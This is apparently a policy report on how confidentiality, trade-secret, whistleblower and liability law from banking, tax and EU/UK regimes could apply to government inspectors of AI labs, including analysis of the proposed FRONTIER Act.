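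A bank that receives a subpoena for confidential examination findings must tell the Fed, appear, and "respectfully decline" to answer. Under the Fed's rule, it must keep declining even if a court orders disclosure, unless the order comes from a federal court that has given the Fed a chance to object. But in 1995 a federal appeals court held, in a case involving Bankers Trust, that the Fed had no power to tell a litigant to disobey a court's order to produce documents.

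Courts separately protect these records through the bank examination privilege, which covers examiners' opinions and recommendations but generally not plain facts. The privilege is qualified, so a judge can override it after weighing how relevant the document is, whether other evidence exists, how serious the case is, what part the government played, and whether disclosure would make examiners timid in future. The privilege belongs to the regulator, so a bank needs the regulator's agreement to use a favorable report in its defense.

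The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, but agencies may withhold material contained in, or related to, examination reports on financial institutions. Courts read this exemption very broadly; a federal judge wrote in 2014 that it "casts a wide net of non-disclosure".

None of this would automatically protect an AI inspectorate's findings. Judges developed the privilege for bank examiners and might not extend it. The exemption would not apply because an AI lab is not a financial institution. The inspectorate could still withhold trade secrets, confidential business information and some internal discussions under other exemptions. But a finding that a lab had rushed its safety tests does not clearly fit any of these categories, and Congress would have to decide whether the public could request it.

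### Showing an inspector a lawyer's memo

Companies normally lose legal privilege over a document once they show it to an outsider, and most federal appeals courts apply this rule even when the outsider is a government investigator. Qwest, a telephone company, gave more than 220,000 pages of privileged documents to the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission under confidentiality agreements. In 2006 an appeals court held that investors suing Qwest could obtain the documents too.

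Congress solved the problem for banks the same year. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), anyone who gives privileged material to a banking regulator in the course of supervision keeps the privilege against everyone else. For example, the regulator can read a memo from the bank's lawyer, and the bank's opponents in court cannot use that disclosure as a reason to demand the memo.

AI labs would need the same protection. After a break-in, a company's lawyers often commission the investigation, partly hoping to keep the report privileged. Without a rule like 1828(x), they would tell the lab to withhold that report from government inspectors, who would then miss what may be the best account of what went wrong. This is probably the easiest bank rule to copy, because it takes one paragraph of law and the public would lose little, since the documents would have been privileged anyway.

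### The arguments for and against secrecy

The OCC's notice gives two main reasons for keeping findings confidential. Disclosure could drive away a bank's customers and investors and even start a run. It could also make examiners reluctant to criticise and banks reluctant to talk openly. The argument about runs is easy to believe, because depositors can ruin a healthy bank by withdrawing their money within hours. The argument about candour is harder to test, because neither examiners nor banks publish their conversations.

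Critics say that secrecy hides the supervisors' own failures. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to a review the Fed published the next month. Secrecy had kept outsiders from asking why examiners let so many problems pile up, and it did not prevent the run, which began after the bank itself announced a loss and a plan to raise money. But publishing the findings a year earlier might only have started the run sooner.

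Banks raised a different complaint with regulators, that limits on what they can share make it harder to fix the problems examiners find and to work with partner companies. The OCC largely agrees, and acknowledges in its notice that the current rules put too much weight on confidentiality and make it hard for the public to hold the agency accountable. It also reports that the mention of criminal penalties has made banks wary of deciding for themselves what is covered, or even of asking for permission to share.

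### How the rules are changing

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, had not significantly revised its disclosure rules in about 30 years. In June, the FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026) proposed letting banks share findings with lawyers, majority shareholders, service providers and some potential merger partners without first asking the agency, provided the recipients sign confidentiality agreements. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) followed with its own proposal in August. According to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), the two proposals together would be the biggest change to the agencies' rules in decades. The Federal Reserve had proposed nothing similar by mid-August.

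The OCC would also narrow its claim to ownership, treating information as its property only while the information was in its possession or subject to its limits on sharing. The rules would no longer mention the federal law against stealing government property, partly because recent court decisions cast doubt on whether a regulator's confidential information is "property". The OCC would stop withholding most records after 25 years, since disclosure is unlikely to inhibit anyone by then.

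Comments on both proposals closed on 5 October, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026). CSBS, the national association of state bank regulators, warned that banks could mistake a state's findings for the FDIC's and accidentally disclose them. An AI lab with both federal and state inspectors would have the same difficulty telling which agency owned each finding in its files.

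The regulators have also promised to better protect the bank information they hold, a concern since the OCC email hack. In July 2026 they said they would restrict the sending and storage of highly sensitive bank information and use alternatives such as reviewing it at the bank (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). The FDIC announced that the regulators would also tell affected banks about a material breach within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevents them from doing so.

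Banks, however, must report their own serious breaches within 36 hours. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, notes that the banks' deadline is in a binding rule, while the regulators' promise is in an unenforceable memo. A lab negotiating the terms of inspection should want the agency's deadline in the statute, because if an inspector's notes on the lab's monitoring gaps leak, the lab needs to know before an attacker uses them.

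### An example: poorly protected weights

The table shows whom an AI lab could tell about a government inspector's finding if Congress gave the inspectorate the Fed's rules or the OCC's proposed ones, with "lab" in place of "bank". In this example, the inspector has written that one contractor's account can copy the model weights without a second person's approval.

| Recipient | Fed's current rules | OCC's proposed rules |
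|---|---|---|
| The lab's board, and staff who need to know | Yes | Yes |
| The cloud company that stores the weights | Yes, with a written agreement | Yes, if it is incorporated in the US, signs an agreement and accepts the regulator's oversight |
| An investor with 25 percent or more of the voting shares | Yes | Yes |
| A possible merger partner | Only with permission | Yes, for up to two per deal, with safeguards |
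| An insurer | Only with permission | Probably only with permission |
| Other shareholders, the press and the public | Only with permission | Only with permission |

The finding would belong to the agency. The lab would still own its access logs, so it could close the account and discuss its security in general terms without asking anyone, but it could not tell outsiders that an inspector had found the problem.

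Under the Fed's rules, everything the agency obtains is its property, and it may disclose that material whenever it thinks this necessary or appropriate. This is tolerable for a bank, because its examination file is mostly about the bank's condition. It would be a problem for an AI lab, whose file might describe a highly valuable training method. AI rules should give the agency ownership of its conclusions but only custody of the lab's technical information. The Fed's regulations contain a small precedent for this, since they exclude from its records anything in its possession that belongs to someone else.

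Sharing examination findings with the board is the part of the bank model that transfers best to AI labs. Directors can order a flaw fixed, and the confidentiality rules don't stop them.

Cloud companies and big investors are harder cases. The cloud company may have to help fix the flaw, but Google and Microsoft both rent computing power to other AI developers while building their own models. The bank rules assume that an affiliate's interests match the bank's, so the OCC would not require affiliates to sign a confidentiality agreement. After OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of the company. If those shares carried votes in proportion, Microsoft could, as an affiliate, learn about a competitor's weak points with fewer formalities than a consultant. An AI version of the rules should give each recipient outside the lab only the information it needs to repair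 the problem.

The rule on insurers also looks wrong for AI. An insurer that knew about a security flaw could charge the lab more for theft coverage until the lab fixed it, which would be a useful incentive. If an insurer asks about known weaknesses, the lab may have to answer, and would then have to choose between breaking the secrecy rule and giving an incomplete answer. The agency could allow a lab to share its overall security rating with its insurer, but not the details behind it. This would create another copy of the rating that could be stolen, but a rating is much less useful to a thief than a description of the flaw.

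Confidentiality can also conflict with securities law, which forbids listed companies to mislead investors. Banks generally handle this by disclosing the underlying problem without mentioning the examiner. A lab could likewise warn investors, based on its own assessment, that its protections against theft have weaknesses, without mentioning the inspector.

Private evaluators have no real equivalent in banking. METR's team at Anthropic can publish its main findings, subject to some redactions. Under bank-style rules, Anthropic could tell METR about the inspector's finding only if METR counted as a service provider and agreed to keep it secret. METR could still report the same flaw if it discovered it independently, but might have trouble proving that it had. Simpson Thacher doubts that even the new proposals make clear which internal documents discussing regulatory problems are secret. Any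 AI law should state that a government finding never prevents a private evaluator from publishing its own work.

The comparison with banks is weakest when it comes to the public. If a bank fails, federal insurance covers most depositors up to $250,000 each, but nothing comparable covers the victims of a cyberattack carried out with stolen model weights. A lab also faces little risk of a run, because customers who leave last do not lose their savings. The argument about candour still applies, since inspectors learn a lot from employees who talk freely, but it is a stronger reason to protect those conversations than to withhold the inspectors' conclusions.

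Publishing the inspector's sentence as written would still be foolish, because a thief could learn from it which account to attack. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, uses a reasonable compromise. It usually gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI inspectorate could likewise keep a security finding secret until the lab had fixed it or a deadline had passed. The deadline should be far shorter than the OCC's 25 years, and the agency could extend it for a stated reason.

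Some weaknesses will remain unfixed after any deadline. By Anthropic's account, no frontier developer can yet stop the most capable attackers. For these weaknesses, the agency could publish its conclusion and withhold the details, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for security at power plants. The commission publishes its inspectors' safety reports, but for security inspections it normally releases little more than a cover letter indicating whether they found problems. Similarly, the agency could tell the public that a model gives real help with a biological weapon without revealing the questions that elicited it.

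### The FRONTIER Act's redacted reports

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would require more openness than the bank rules do. The largest AI developers would have to hire private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. The bill covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The verifiers would not be government staff, but Congress could apply the bill's publication rules to embedded inspectors. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

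At least every six months, a verifier would have to send a report to the department and the company at the same time, so the company could not revise it first. Within 30 days the company would have to publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report. It could black out passages only as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its "risk-prevention mechanisms", public safety, national security or personal privacy, and would have to describe and justify what it removed. The department and the attorney general could ask for the full text.

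In the example, the published report might note that the company withheld one finding because the details would help attackers. A foreign intelligence service would learn little from that, because most reports would probably contain a similar entry, but unfortunately the public would learn little too.

The exception for risk-prevention mechanisms worries me less for what it would protect than for how much it could cover.

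## What happens if an official discloses a lab's trade secrets?

A US official who discloses a lab's trade secrets commits a crime, but the main law against it carries at most a year in prison and loss of their job. An official who sold the secrets could face 10 years, or 15 if the sale was meant to help a foreign government. The lab would probably recover little money. It could sue the federal government over some leaks, mainly careless ones and cases where the agency itself published the secrets. If an inspector secretly sold a training method, the lab would have to sue the inspector, who could not pay for the damage, and the buyer, who might be in another country.

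### The Trade Secrets Act

The main law is the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905). It makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose, without legal authority, certain information about a company that they learned through their work. This includes trade secrets and information about the company's processes, operations, style of work or equipment. An inspector who told a friend how a lab organises its training teams would probably break the law, even if no rival would pay for the information.

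The Act has gaps that matter for inspection. It punishes only disclosure, so an inspector who copied files to a home computer, or traded shares based on them, would have to be prosecuted under other laws. It does not mention former officials, so a defence lawyer could argue that an inspector who resigned before talking had committed no offence. It also covers very few outsiders, such as company employees on loan to an agency under a particular exchange programme. It would not cover a typical private evaluator working under a government contract.

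The U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, part of an archived manual for prosecutors, also requires proof that the official knew a law, a regulation or the agency's official policy forbade the disclosure. The test comes from Judge Garwood's 1989 opinion in the case of Wallace Wallington, a customs employee who appealed his conviction. An inspectorate should therefore list the kinds of lab information that are secret and have its inspectors sign the list, or a leaker could plausibly claim not to have known.

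Prosecutions under section 1905 of the U.S. Code, *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, are rare. Syracuse University's Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse lists two in fiscal year 2026. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the count ran only to about August and such counts usually record only the lead charge in each case. Some of the known cases have nothing to do with industry. A U.S. Department of Justice brief describes one in which two people were convicted for warning a customs inspector that he was under investigation for drug trafficking.

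Although prosecutions under section 1905 are rare, prosecutors often have a better charge against leakers. They charged the bank examiners and the FDA chemist who misused company information with other crimes, such as theft of government property and securities fraud. But an inspector who knew how rarely the government enforces section 1905 would not find it very frightening.

Bank examiners are also subject to section 1906, which carries the same maximum of one year in prison. It forbids them to reveal only two things, the names of a bank's borrowers and the collateral for their loans, so it would not cover the supervisory rating that Rohit Bansal passed on at Goldman Sachs. An AI version would need a much wider definition of what is secret. But section 1906 applies to examiners "public or private", and that wording is worth copying because it would bind private evaluators as well as government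 inspectors.

### Selling a secret

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 carries much heavier penalties and applies to anyone, not only officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains its two offences. One of them, theft of trade secrets under section 1832, carries up to 10 years in prison and a fine of $250,000 or twice the gain or loss, whichever is greater. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended someone other than the owner to profit, and knew or intended that the theft would harm the owner.

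Economic espionage, under section 1831, carries up to 15 years in prison and a maximum fine of at least $5 million. Prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, its agent or a body it controls, though the benefit can be strategic or reputational rather than financial. Judge Chhabria found that proof missing in Linwei Ding's case, so an inspector who sold secrets through a foreign company might well face only the lesser charge.

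The Act should now cover a training method that a lab keeps to itself but uses to build a model for paying customers. It once covered only secrets connected with products that companies put on the market. In 2012 an appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a Goldman Sachs programmer who had taken the code of the bank's trading system, because the bank used the system internally and never sold it. Congress then widened the wording to cover products and services used in commerce.

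The Justice Department believes the Act also covers secrets that a thief memorises. But in its guidance it warns prosecutors that defendants may argue that "great minds think alike", and says that physical evidence of copying helps in every case. If an inspector memorised a short idea and sold it, the only evidence might be messages to the buyer.

Attempted theft of trade secrets carries the same penalty as theft, and several appeals courts have held that the information does not have to be a real secret as long as the defendant believes it is. If investigators suspect an official, the inspectorate and the lab could therefore agree to show that official a fake training method and watch where it goes.

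Prison sentences can be long. In 2026 a judge sentenced Peter Williams, a former general manager at a US defence contractor, to 87 months for selling hacking tools to a Russian broker, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. That is more than seven times the maximum under section 1905. Williams also had to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury watches.

Prosecutors also take few cases of this kind. The Syracuse centre lists six prosecutions and three convictions under the U.S. Code's *Theft of trade secrets* in fiscal year 2026, which is also incomplete. Law360's *When Trade Secret Litigation And Criminal Law Collide* (2025) attributes the scarcity of prosecutions to limited resources and the high burden of proof, and predicts that prosecutors will prefer cases with foreign actors or massive harm. An inspector who sold secrets to a Chinese lab would almost certainly get their attention,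 but one who passed them to a former classmate at another American lab might not.

These laws do not make inspection itself a crime, because the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions*, section 1833, exempts "otherwise lawful activity" by federal, state and local government bodies. The exemption would cover an inspector copying training code under a valid order, but not later selling it, because the sale would be neither lawful nor an act of the agency.

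### Tax secrecy, a tougher model

Congress has been much stricter about tax returns. Under section 7213 of the Internal Revenue Code, an official who wilfully discloses a return, or information from one, commits a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. The section explicitly covers former officials and contractors, as well as people who publish a return leaked to them or pay for one. Another section makes it a crime for an official even to look at a return without authority. Until 1976, leaking a return was a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison, much like a violation of section 1905 today.

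Under the tax code, an official who reveals the operations or equipment of a manufacturer they visited on duty commits a misdemeanour, but revealing software that the tax authority obtained under its special software rules is a felony. A lab's training code seems closer to software than to a manufacturer's operations or equipment.

Taxpayers can also sue the United States for damages under Section 7431 of the tax code if an official leaks their return, even through negligence. The award is $1,000 for each leak or the taxpayer's actual losses, whichever is greater, plus punitive damages if the official acted wilfully or with gross negligence. The taxpayer has two years from discovering the leak to sue. The government must tell the taxpayer if prosecutors charge someone over the leak or the agency proposes to discipline an employee for it.

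The best-known recent case suggests that victims may be unable to hold the government liable when a contractor leaks their information. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the Internal Revenue Service, gave news organisations the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to the maximum of five years in prison. Ken Griffin, a hedge fund manager whose records he had leaked, sued the government. Under section 7431 of the tax code, victims can sue the government only for leaks by its own employees, and otherwise have to sue the leaker. The government argued that Littlejohn was not its employee. Griffin settled in 2024 in return for a public apology.

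A similar law for AI labs would fill most of the gaps in section 1905. It should make the government responsible for contractors, since an inspectorate short of technical staff would probably hire some. The main objection is cost, because a leaked training method could lead to a claim for hundreds of millions of dollars, while a leaked tax return rarely costs its owner much. Congress might insist on a cap on damages. Inspectors might also become too nervous to discuss a real danger with colleagues if a misjudged conversation could bring five years in prison. Tax law partly addresses that worry by making only wilful disclosure a crime and leaving careless disclosure to the civil courts.

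### Inspectors who report a danger

Section 1833 protects some disclosures that an inspector may have good reason to make. Nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, as long as the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets included in court filings made under seal. Companies must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors, or they cannot claim extra damages or legal fees from an employee they failed to tell.

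The immunity also makes inspectors more useful, because lab employees who suspect that a secret training process is illegal can lawfully tell them about it. Telling a private evaluator is riskier. The law covers reports that reach an official indirectly, which might include a report made through an evaluator, but the employee would be relying on a court to agree.

The immunity covers reports of a "violation of law", but few laws limit how dangerous an AI model may be, so an employee who believes a model could help build a biological weapon may have no violation to report. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or foreign regulators. It protects people from trade secret claims but does not stop their employer from firing them.

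Federal employees have separate protection against retaliation. The Project On Government Oversight's *Caught Between Conscience and Career* explains that managers may not punish staff for lawfully disclosing what they reasonably believe is evidence of illegality, gross mismanagement or gross waste. The same law covers disclosures about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, a ground that fits AI concerns much better than illegality does.

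An inspector can take secret material to the agency's inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent body that investigates retaliation. Going to the press is much riskier, because whistleblower protection does not cover disclosures that a statute specifically forbids. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to take marshals off some overnight flights. The government had fired him under a regulation, and the Court held that a regulation was not enough to remove the protection. Section 1905 is a statute, but a very general one, so a court would have to decide whether it "specifically" forbids a disclosure.

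An inspector who went to the press out of concern would probably not be guilty of theft under section 1832, which requires an intended economic benefit. Section 1905 has no such requirement, so an inspector who revealed that a lab had hidden a dangerous test result could be prosecuted under it for describing the lab's "operations", although a jury might be reluctant to convict.

Whistleblower protections exclude political appointees and people whose jobs involve significant policy-making or advisory duties, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* by the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises Congress. Ordinary inspectors should be covered, but the head of an inspectorate who advised the president on blocking a model might not be, and that person could have the most to report.

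### Three cases on what a company can recover

A lab cannot sue under section 1905. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the car maker tried to stop a defence agency from releasing reports about the company's workforce that had been requested under the Freedom of Information Act. The Supreme Court held that section 1905 is a criminal law and gives companies no right to sue. However, it also held that a court can review an agency's decision to release records and set it aside if the release would break section 1905.

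*Chrysler* helps a lab most when it knows about a release in advance. Since 1987 an executive order has required agencies to notify companies before releasing commercial information that could cause them substantial competitive harm, so a lab would usually have time to go to court. *Chrysler* does not protect against leaks, which come without notice. It is also weaker once the agency has released the records, since a court cannot undo what competitors have learned. The lab could not count on a prosecution either, because the Justice Department's manual rules out using section 1905 against officials who release records in a good-faith attempt to comply with the Freedom of Information Act.

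*Jerome Stevens v. FDA* (2005) arose after the FDA posted on its website some details of how Jerome Stevens, a small drug company, made a thyroid medicine it had developed. The company had given the agency this information, and it alleged that competitors could use what was posted. It sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes the United States liable for many wrongs its employees commit on the job.

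The government relied on an exception for decisions that involve an official's discretion. The appeals court in Washington rejected the argument, because section 1905 and the drug laws leave officials no discretion to disclose trade secrets. The ruling only let Jerome Stevens's claim proceed, so the company still had to prove that the material was secret and that it had lost money. But the ruling is probably the most helpful precedent for a lab whose secrets an agency publishes by mistake.

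In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Constitution, so the government may have to pay if it takes one by disclosing it. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, and objected when a new law let the agency publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on the promises in force when it handed over the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law let companies mark data as a trade secret and guaranteed that the agency would keep it confidential, so disclosing data from those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted after 1978, because it knew the law then allowed disclosure. It had no claim for data from before 1972 either. The Court refused to treat section 1905 as a promise of secrecy, since it only sets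 penalties for officials.

A lab's legal position would therefore depend largely on the wording of the AI inspection law. If the law promised to keep training methods secret, a later decision to publish them could oblige the government to pay the lab. If the law warned that the agency might publish them, labs might have no claim. Labs could still argue that they had no real choice about disclosure. Monsanto submitted its data to sell pesticides, and it could have chosen not to sell them. In 2002 an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish tobacco companies' ingredient lists, partly because the companies got nothing special in return for giving up their secrets. A lab under compulsory inspection would be in a similar position to the tobacco companies.

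### An example: an inspector gives a training method to a rival

Suppose a government inspector at Lab A learns a method that cuts the cost of large training runs by 10 percent. The inspector describes it to a friend at a rival, Lab B, in return for the promise of a job, and Lab B starts using it. Lab A could bring several legal claims, but each has a serious problem.

| Claim | Against whom | Main obstacle |
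|---|---|---|
| Trade secret theft (Defend Trade Secrets Act or state law) | The inspector | The inspector cannot pay |
| Trade secret theft (the same laws) | Lab B | Proving that Lab B knew, or should have known, where the method came from |
| Federal Tort Claims Act, as in *Jerome Stevens* | The United States | The inspector was acting for personal gain, not doing the job |
| Taking of property, as in *Monsanto* | The United States | The government did not authorise the disclosure |
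| Breach of a confidentiality agreement | The United States | Compulsory inspection may not involve an agreement |
| Court review, as in *Chrysler* | The agency | The method is already out, and review brings no damages |

Lab A's strongest claim is against Lab B. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue anyone who acquires it knowing, or having reason to know, that it came from someone who had a duty to protect it. A court can order Lab B to stop using the method and to pay Lab A for its losses and for Lab B's gains. If Lab B acted wilfully, the court can award up to twice that amount on top. The court normally cannot stop the inspector from taking the job just because of what the inspector knows.

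Lab A would first have to discover the leak, which is hard when it cannot see how Lab B trains its models. If the agency had inspectors at both companies, they would be best placed to notice, but they might be reluctant to report a colleague. Lab B's engineers could then argue that they had invented the method themselves. To disprove this, Lab A would have to describe the method in detail to the court and to Lab B's lawyers. Judges can restrict who sees such evidence, but the lawsuit would still create more copies of the secret.

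The claims against the government fail because the inspector acted corruptly. Courts usually ask whether an employee was at least partly trying to serve the employer, and an inspector who was trying to get a job was not. Lab A could argue instead that the agency hired or supervised the inspector badly, but courts tend to treat hiring and supervision as the kind of discretionary decision that the Federal Tort Claims Act protects.

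If the inspector had instead been careless and let the method slip in a question to Lab B's engineers during an inspection, the result would be nearly the opposite. The inspector was doing the job, so the law would make the United States the defendant in the inspector's place, and *Jerome Stevens* would help Lab A. Lab B would have done nothing wrong by hearing the question, and if Lab B had already built on the idea, Lab A might struggle to stop it from using it. The government would therefore be more likely to pay for a careless disclosure than a corrupt one, even though the lab's loss would be the same.

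Congress could require the government to compensate a lab whenever an inspector discloses its trade secrets, whatever the motive. That would give the inspector's agency a financial reason to vet and monitor its staff. It would also leave taxpayers insuring some of the richest companies in the world, which is a reasonable argument for capping payments or covering only secrets the inspector used legal powers to obtain.

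### Why money may not repair the loss

The first problem is that the loss could be far more than an inspector could pay. If the method saves Lab B 10 percent on a $1 billion training run, it is worth about $100 million the first time Lab B uses it. An inspector earning $190,000 a year would need more than 500 years' pay to cover that. Oblon's *The Economic Espionage Act* quotes a 1990s argument for making trade secret theft a federal crime, which described the typical thief as "a young engineer who has few resources". An inspector would be in much the same position.

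Courts can order convicted thieves to compensate their victims, but judges need evidence of a loss, and research secrets have no market price. Ding, who took thousands of pages from Google, had to pay nearly $190,000. Even if that covered every cost Google could document, it was surely a small fraction of what Google had spent developing the technology.

Delay is another problem. At the rate of progress that RAND cites, a given result would take about 4 percent as much computing power after three years. By the end of a three-year lawsuit, a method that had given Lab A a lead might be worth very little, so an order to stop using it would be nearly pointless. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but only if Lab A discovers the leak quickly.

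Some of the harm would fall on people outside Lab A who had no legal claim against anybody. If the buyer were a foreign military, American courts could not make it stop using the secrets. If a leaked security flaw let criminals steal a model's weights, Lab A might recover its own losses in full while the weights remained in circulation. Legal remedies therefore work mainly as a deterrent, and a weak one against the most dangerous buyers.

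### How the EU and UK differ

The EU has a broad duty of secrecy with few penalties. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids members and staff of EU institutions from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, particularly about companies. Unlike section 1905, it explicitly still applies after they leave their jobs. An official who breaks it can lose their job and part of their pension. The EU has no general criminal code, so a prosecution would depend on national law, and the official's institution might first have to waive the immunity that covers official acts.

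Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. That duty should also cover outside experts whom the Commission hires to evaluate a model. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data once they no longer need it. American law has no general equivalent of the deletion rule. Such a rule would have limited the damage from a breach like the one at the OCC.

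Article 78 of the EU AI Act sets no penalty for leaking, and its protection for source code has exceptions. These come from the EU's trade secrets directive, which allows disclosures that exercise freedom of expression or reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest. The EU's whistleblower directive goes further than American law by protecting some people who go public, for example if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. EU officials come under separate staff rules, so the whistleblower directive would mainly help lab employees and national inspectors.

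Companies can sue the EU for damage its officials cause in their work. The best-known case involved an informant, Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. In 1973 he gave the Commission documents about the company's unlawful sales practices. The Commission later gave Roche copies that helped the company identify him. Swiss police arrested him, and a Swiss court convicted him of economic espionage. In 1985 the European Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay half of his losses. It held him responsible for the other half because he had failed to protect himself.

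A year later the court ruled on a case closer to a leak, in which the Commission had given documents from the chemicals company AKZO to a competitor that had complained about AKZO. The court held that the Commission should have let AKZO challenge the decision before handing over the documents. The European rule is similar to *Chrysler* and has the same weakness, since it only helps a company that hears about the disclosure in time.

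In Britain, staff of financial regulators who disclose confidential information in breach of section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act can be imprisoned for up to two years under section 352. The offence also covers people who received the information from the regulator. Defendants can avoid conviction by showing that they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, that the information was confidential, and that they took all reasonable care.

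Section 352 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 makes it a crime for financial regulators' staff to disclose firms' confidential information without authority, but no such offence protects AI labs. The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement, and no law gives it inspection powers, so a lab would have to rely mainly on its contract with the institute and on the ordinary law of confidence. Parliament could copy section 352, but an inspector who then told the press about a hidden danger would face prosecution and lose protection against dismissal, because British employment law doesn't protect whistleblowers whose disclosure is itself a crime.

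In 2020 the UK Supreme Court also declined to hold an employer liable for a malicious leak. Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, had published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues in 2014. The court ruled that Morrisons was not liable because Skelton was pursuing a personal vendetta rather than doing his job. A lab that sued the British government over a vengeful inspector's leak would probably face the same obstacle as Lab A in the American example.

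### The FRONTIER Act's immunity for verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill that would require licensed private verifiers, contains no penalty for leaking. Developers that broke its verification rules would face fines of up to $1 million a day, and anyone who wilfully defied an emergency order could get 10 years in prison. A verifier that leaked a lab's secrets would risk losing its licence, because the Commerce Department would have to revoke the licence of any verifier that failed in its duties. Section 1905 would cover the department's own staff but not verifiers.

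The bill lets a developer impose reasonable, narrowly tailored security and confidentiality requirements on its verifier, and the same obligations would apply to subcontractors. A lab could presumably sue for breach of those terms, or under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. It could not expect a verifier to be able to pay as much in damages as the federal government, so it would need to check the verifier's insurance before letting anyone in.

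Verifiers would also get immunity from some lawsuits, but not from those over ordinary leaks. The immunity applies to losses connected with a "catastrophic risk" that has happened. The bill defines this as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, and in which a model helped with a weapon, acted criminally without human oversight or escaped control. If a verifier's employee sold Lab A's training method and Lab B used it to save money, Lab A could sue because no catastrophe would have occurred.

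The immunity becomes a problem if a leak leads to a disaster. Suppose a verifier's employee sells details of an unfixed security flaw, thieves use it to steal the model's weights, and the stolen model helps somebody kill hundreds of people. The verifier would be immune from claims relating to the disaster, except claims for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which would require clear and convincing evidence. The lab could not recover its losses from the verifier, but it might be able to sue the employee, since the clause names only the verifier. The bill would be better if it excluded losses from unauthorised disclosure, because the immunity is meant to protect verifiers that miss a danger in good faith.

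The bill also has no whistleblower clause. It would create a confidential channel for the public to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and a verifier's employee could presumably use it. But the bill would not stop the verifier from firing that employee afterwards, and a verifier that depends on labs for its income would have a reason to do so.

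## Who else could see what inspectors find?

A lab that trusts its inspector might still worry about who else could read the reports. Unless Congress wrote a stricter rule, the findings could reach the White House, any congressional committee that demanded them, and almost any federal official with a work reason to see them. State officials, courts, the public and allied governments would probably see less.

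Suppose an inspector finds that an unreleased model can break into the control systems of water utilities, and that it gained this ability after a particular change in how the lab trains its models. The inspector's report would contain a warning that many people need, along with an algorithmic secret that hardly any of them need to know.

### Other agencies

The inspector's agency would want to tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps utilities protect themselves, what the inspector found. The report would probably count as "controlled unclassified information", a category for sensitive unclassified material that includes companies' proprietary information. Federal rules let agencies share such material for any "lawful government purpose", roughly anything within the government's legal authority. An agency can mark a document for federal employees only,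 but someone has to choose to. The Trade Secrets Act adds little protection, because it punishes only disclosures that the law does not authorise.

A March 2025 executive order against "information silos" directs agency heads to give officials chosen by the president or the agencies full access to unclassified records, as far as the law allows, and to remove internal guidance that gets in the way of sharing. An inspectorate's promise to keep a lab's training methods confidential might count as such guidance, so a statute would protect the lab better.

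Testing before release already spreads knowledge of the strongest models across several agencies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the executive order behind the voluntary scheme, assigns this testing to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, in consultation with the Commerce Department and White House officials. The NSA's director decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered". Breaking Defense (2026) described the NSA's role as central.

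The order subjects the government's access to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider risk. A company could not rely on those words in court, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. Outsiders also cannot check which protections the agencies adopted, because the framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News (2026).

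### The White House

No general law keeps a cabinet department's findings from the president's staff, and CAISSI has moved closer to the White House. Around April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited the White House's science policy chief, Michael Kratsios, and its National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. By October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to report to the two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the move.

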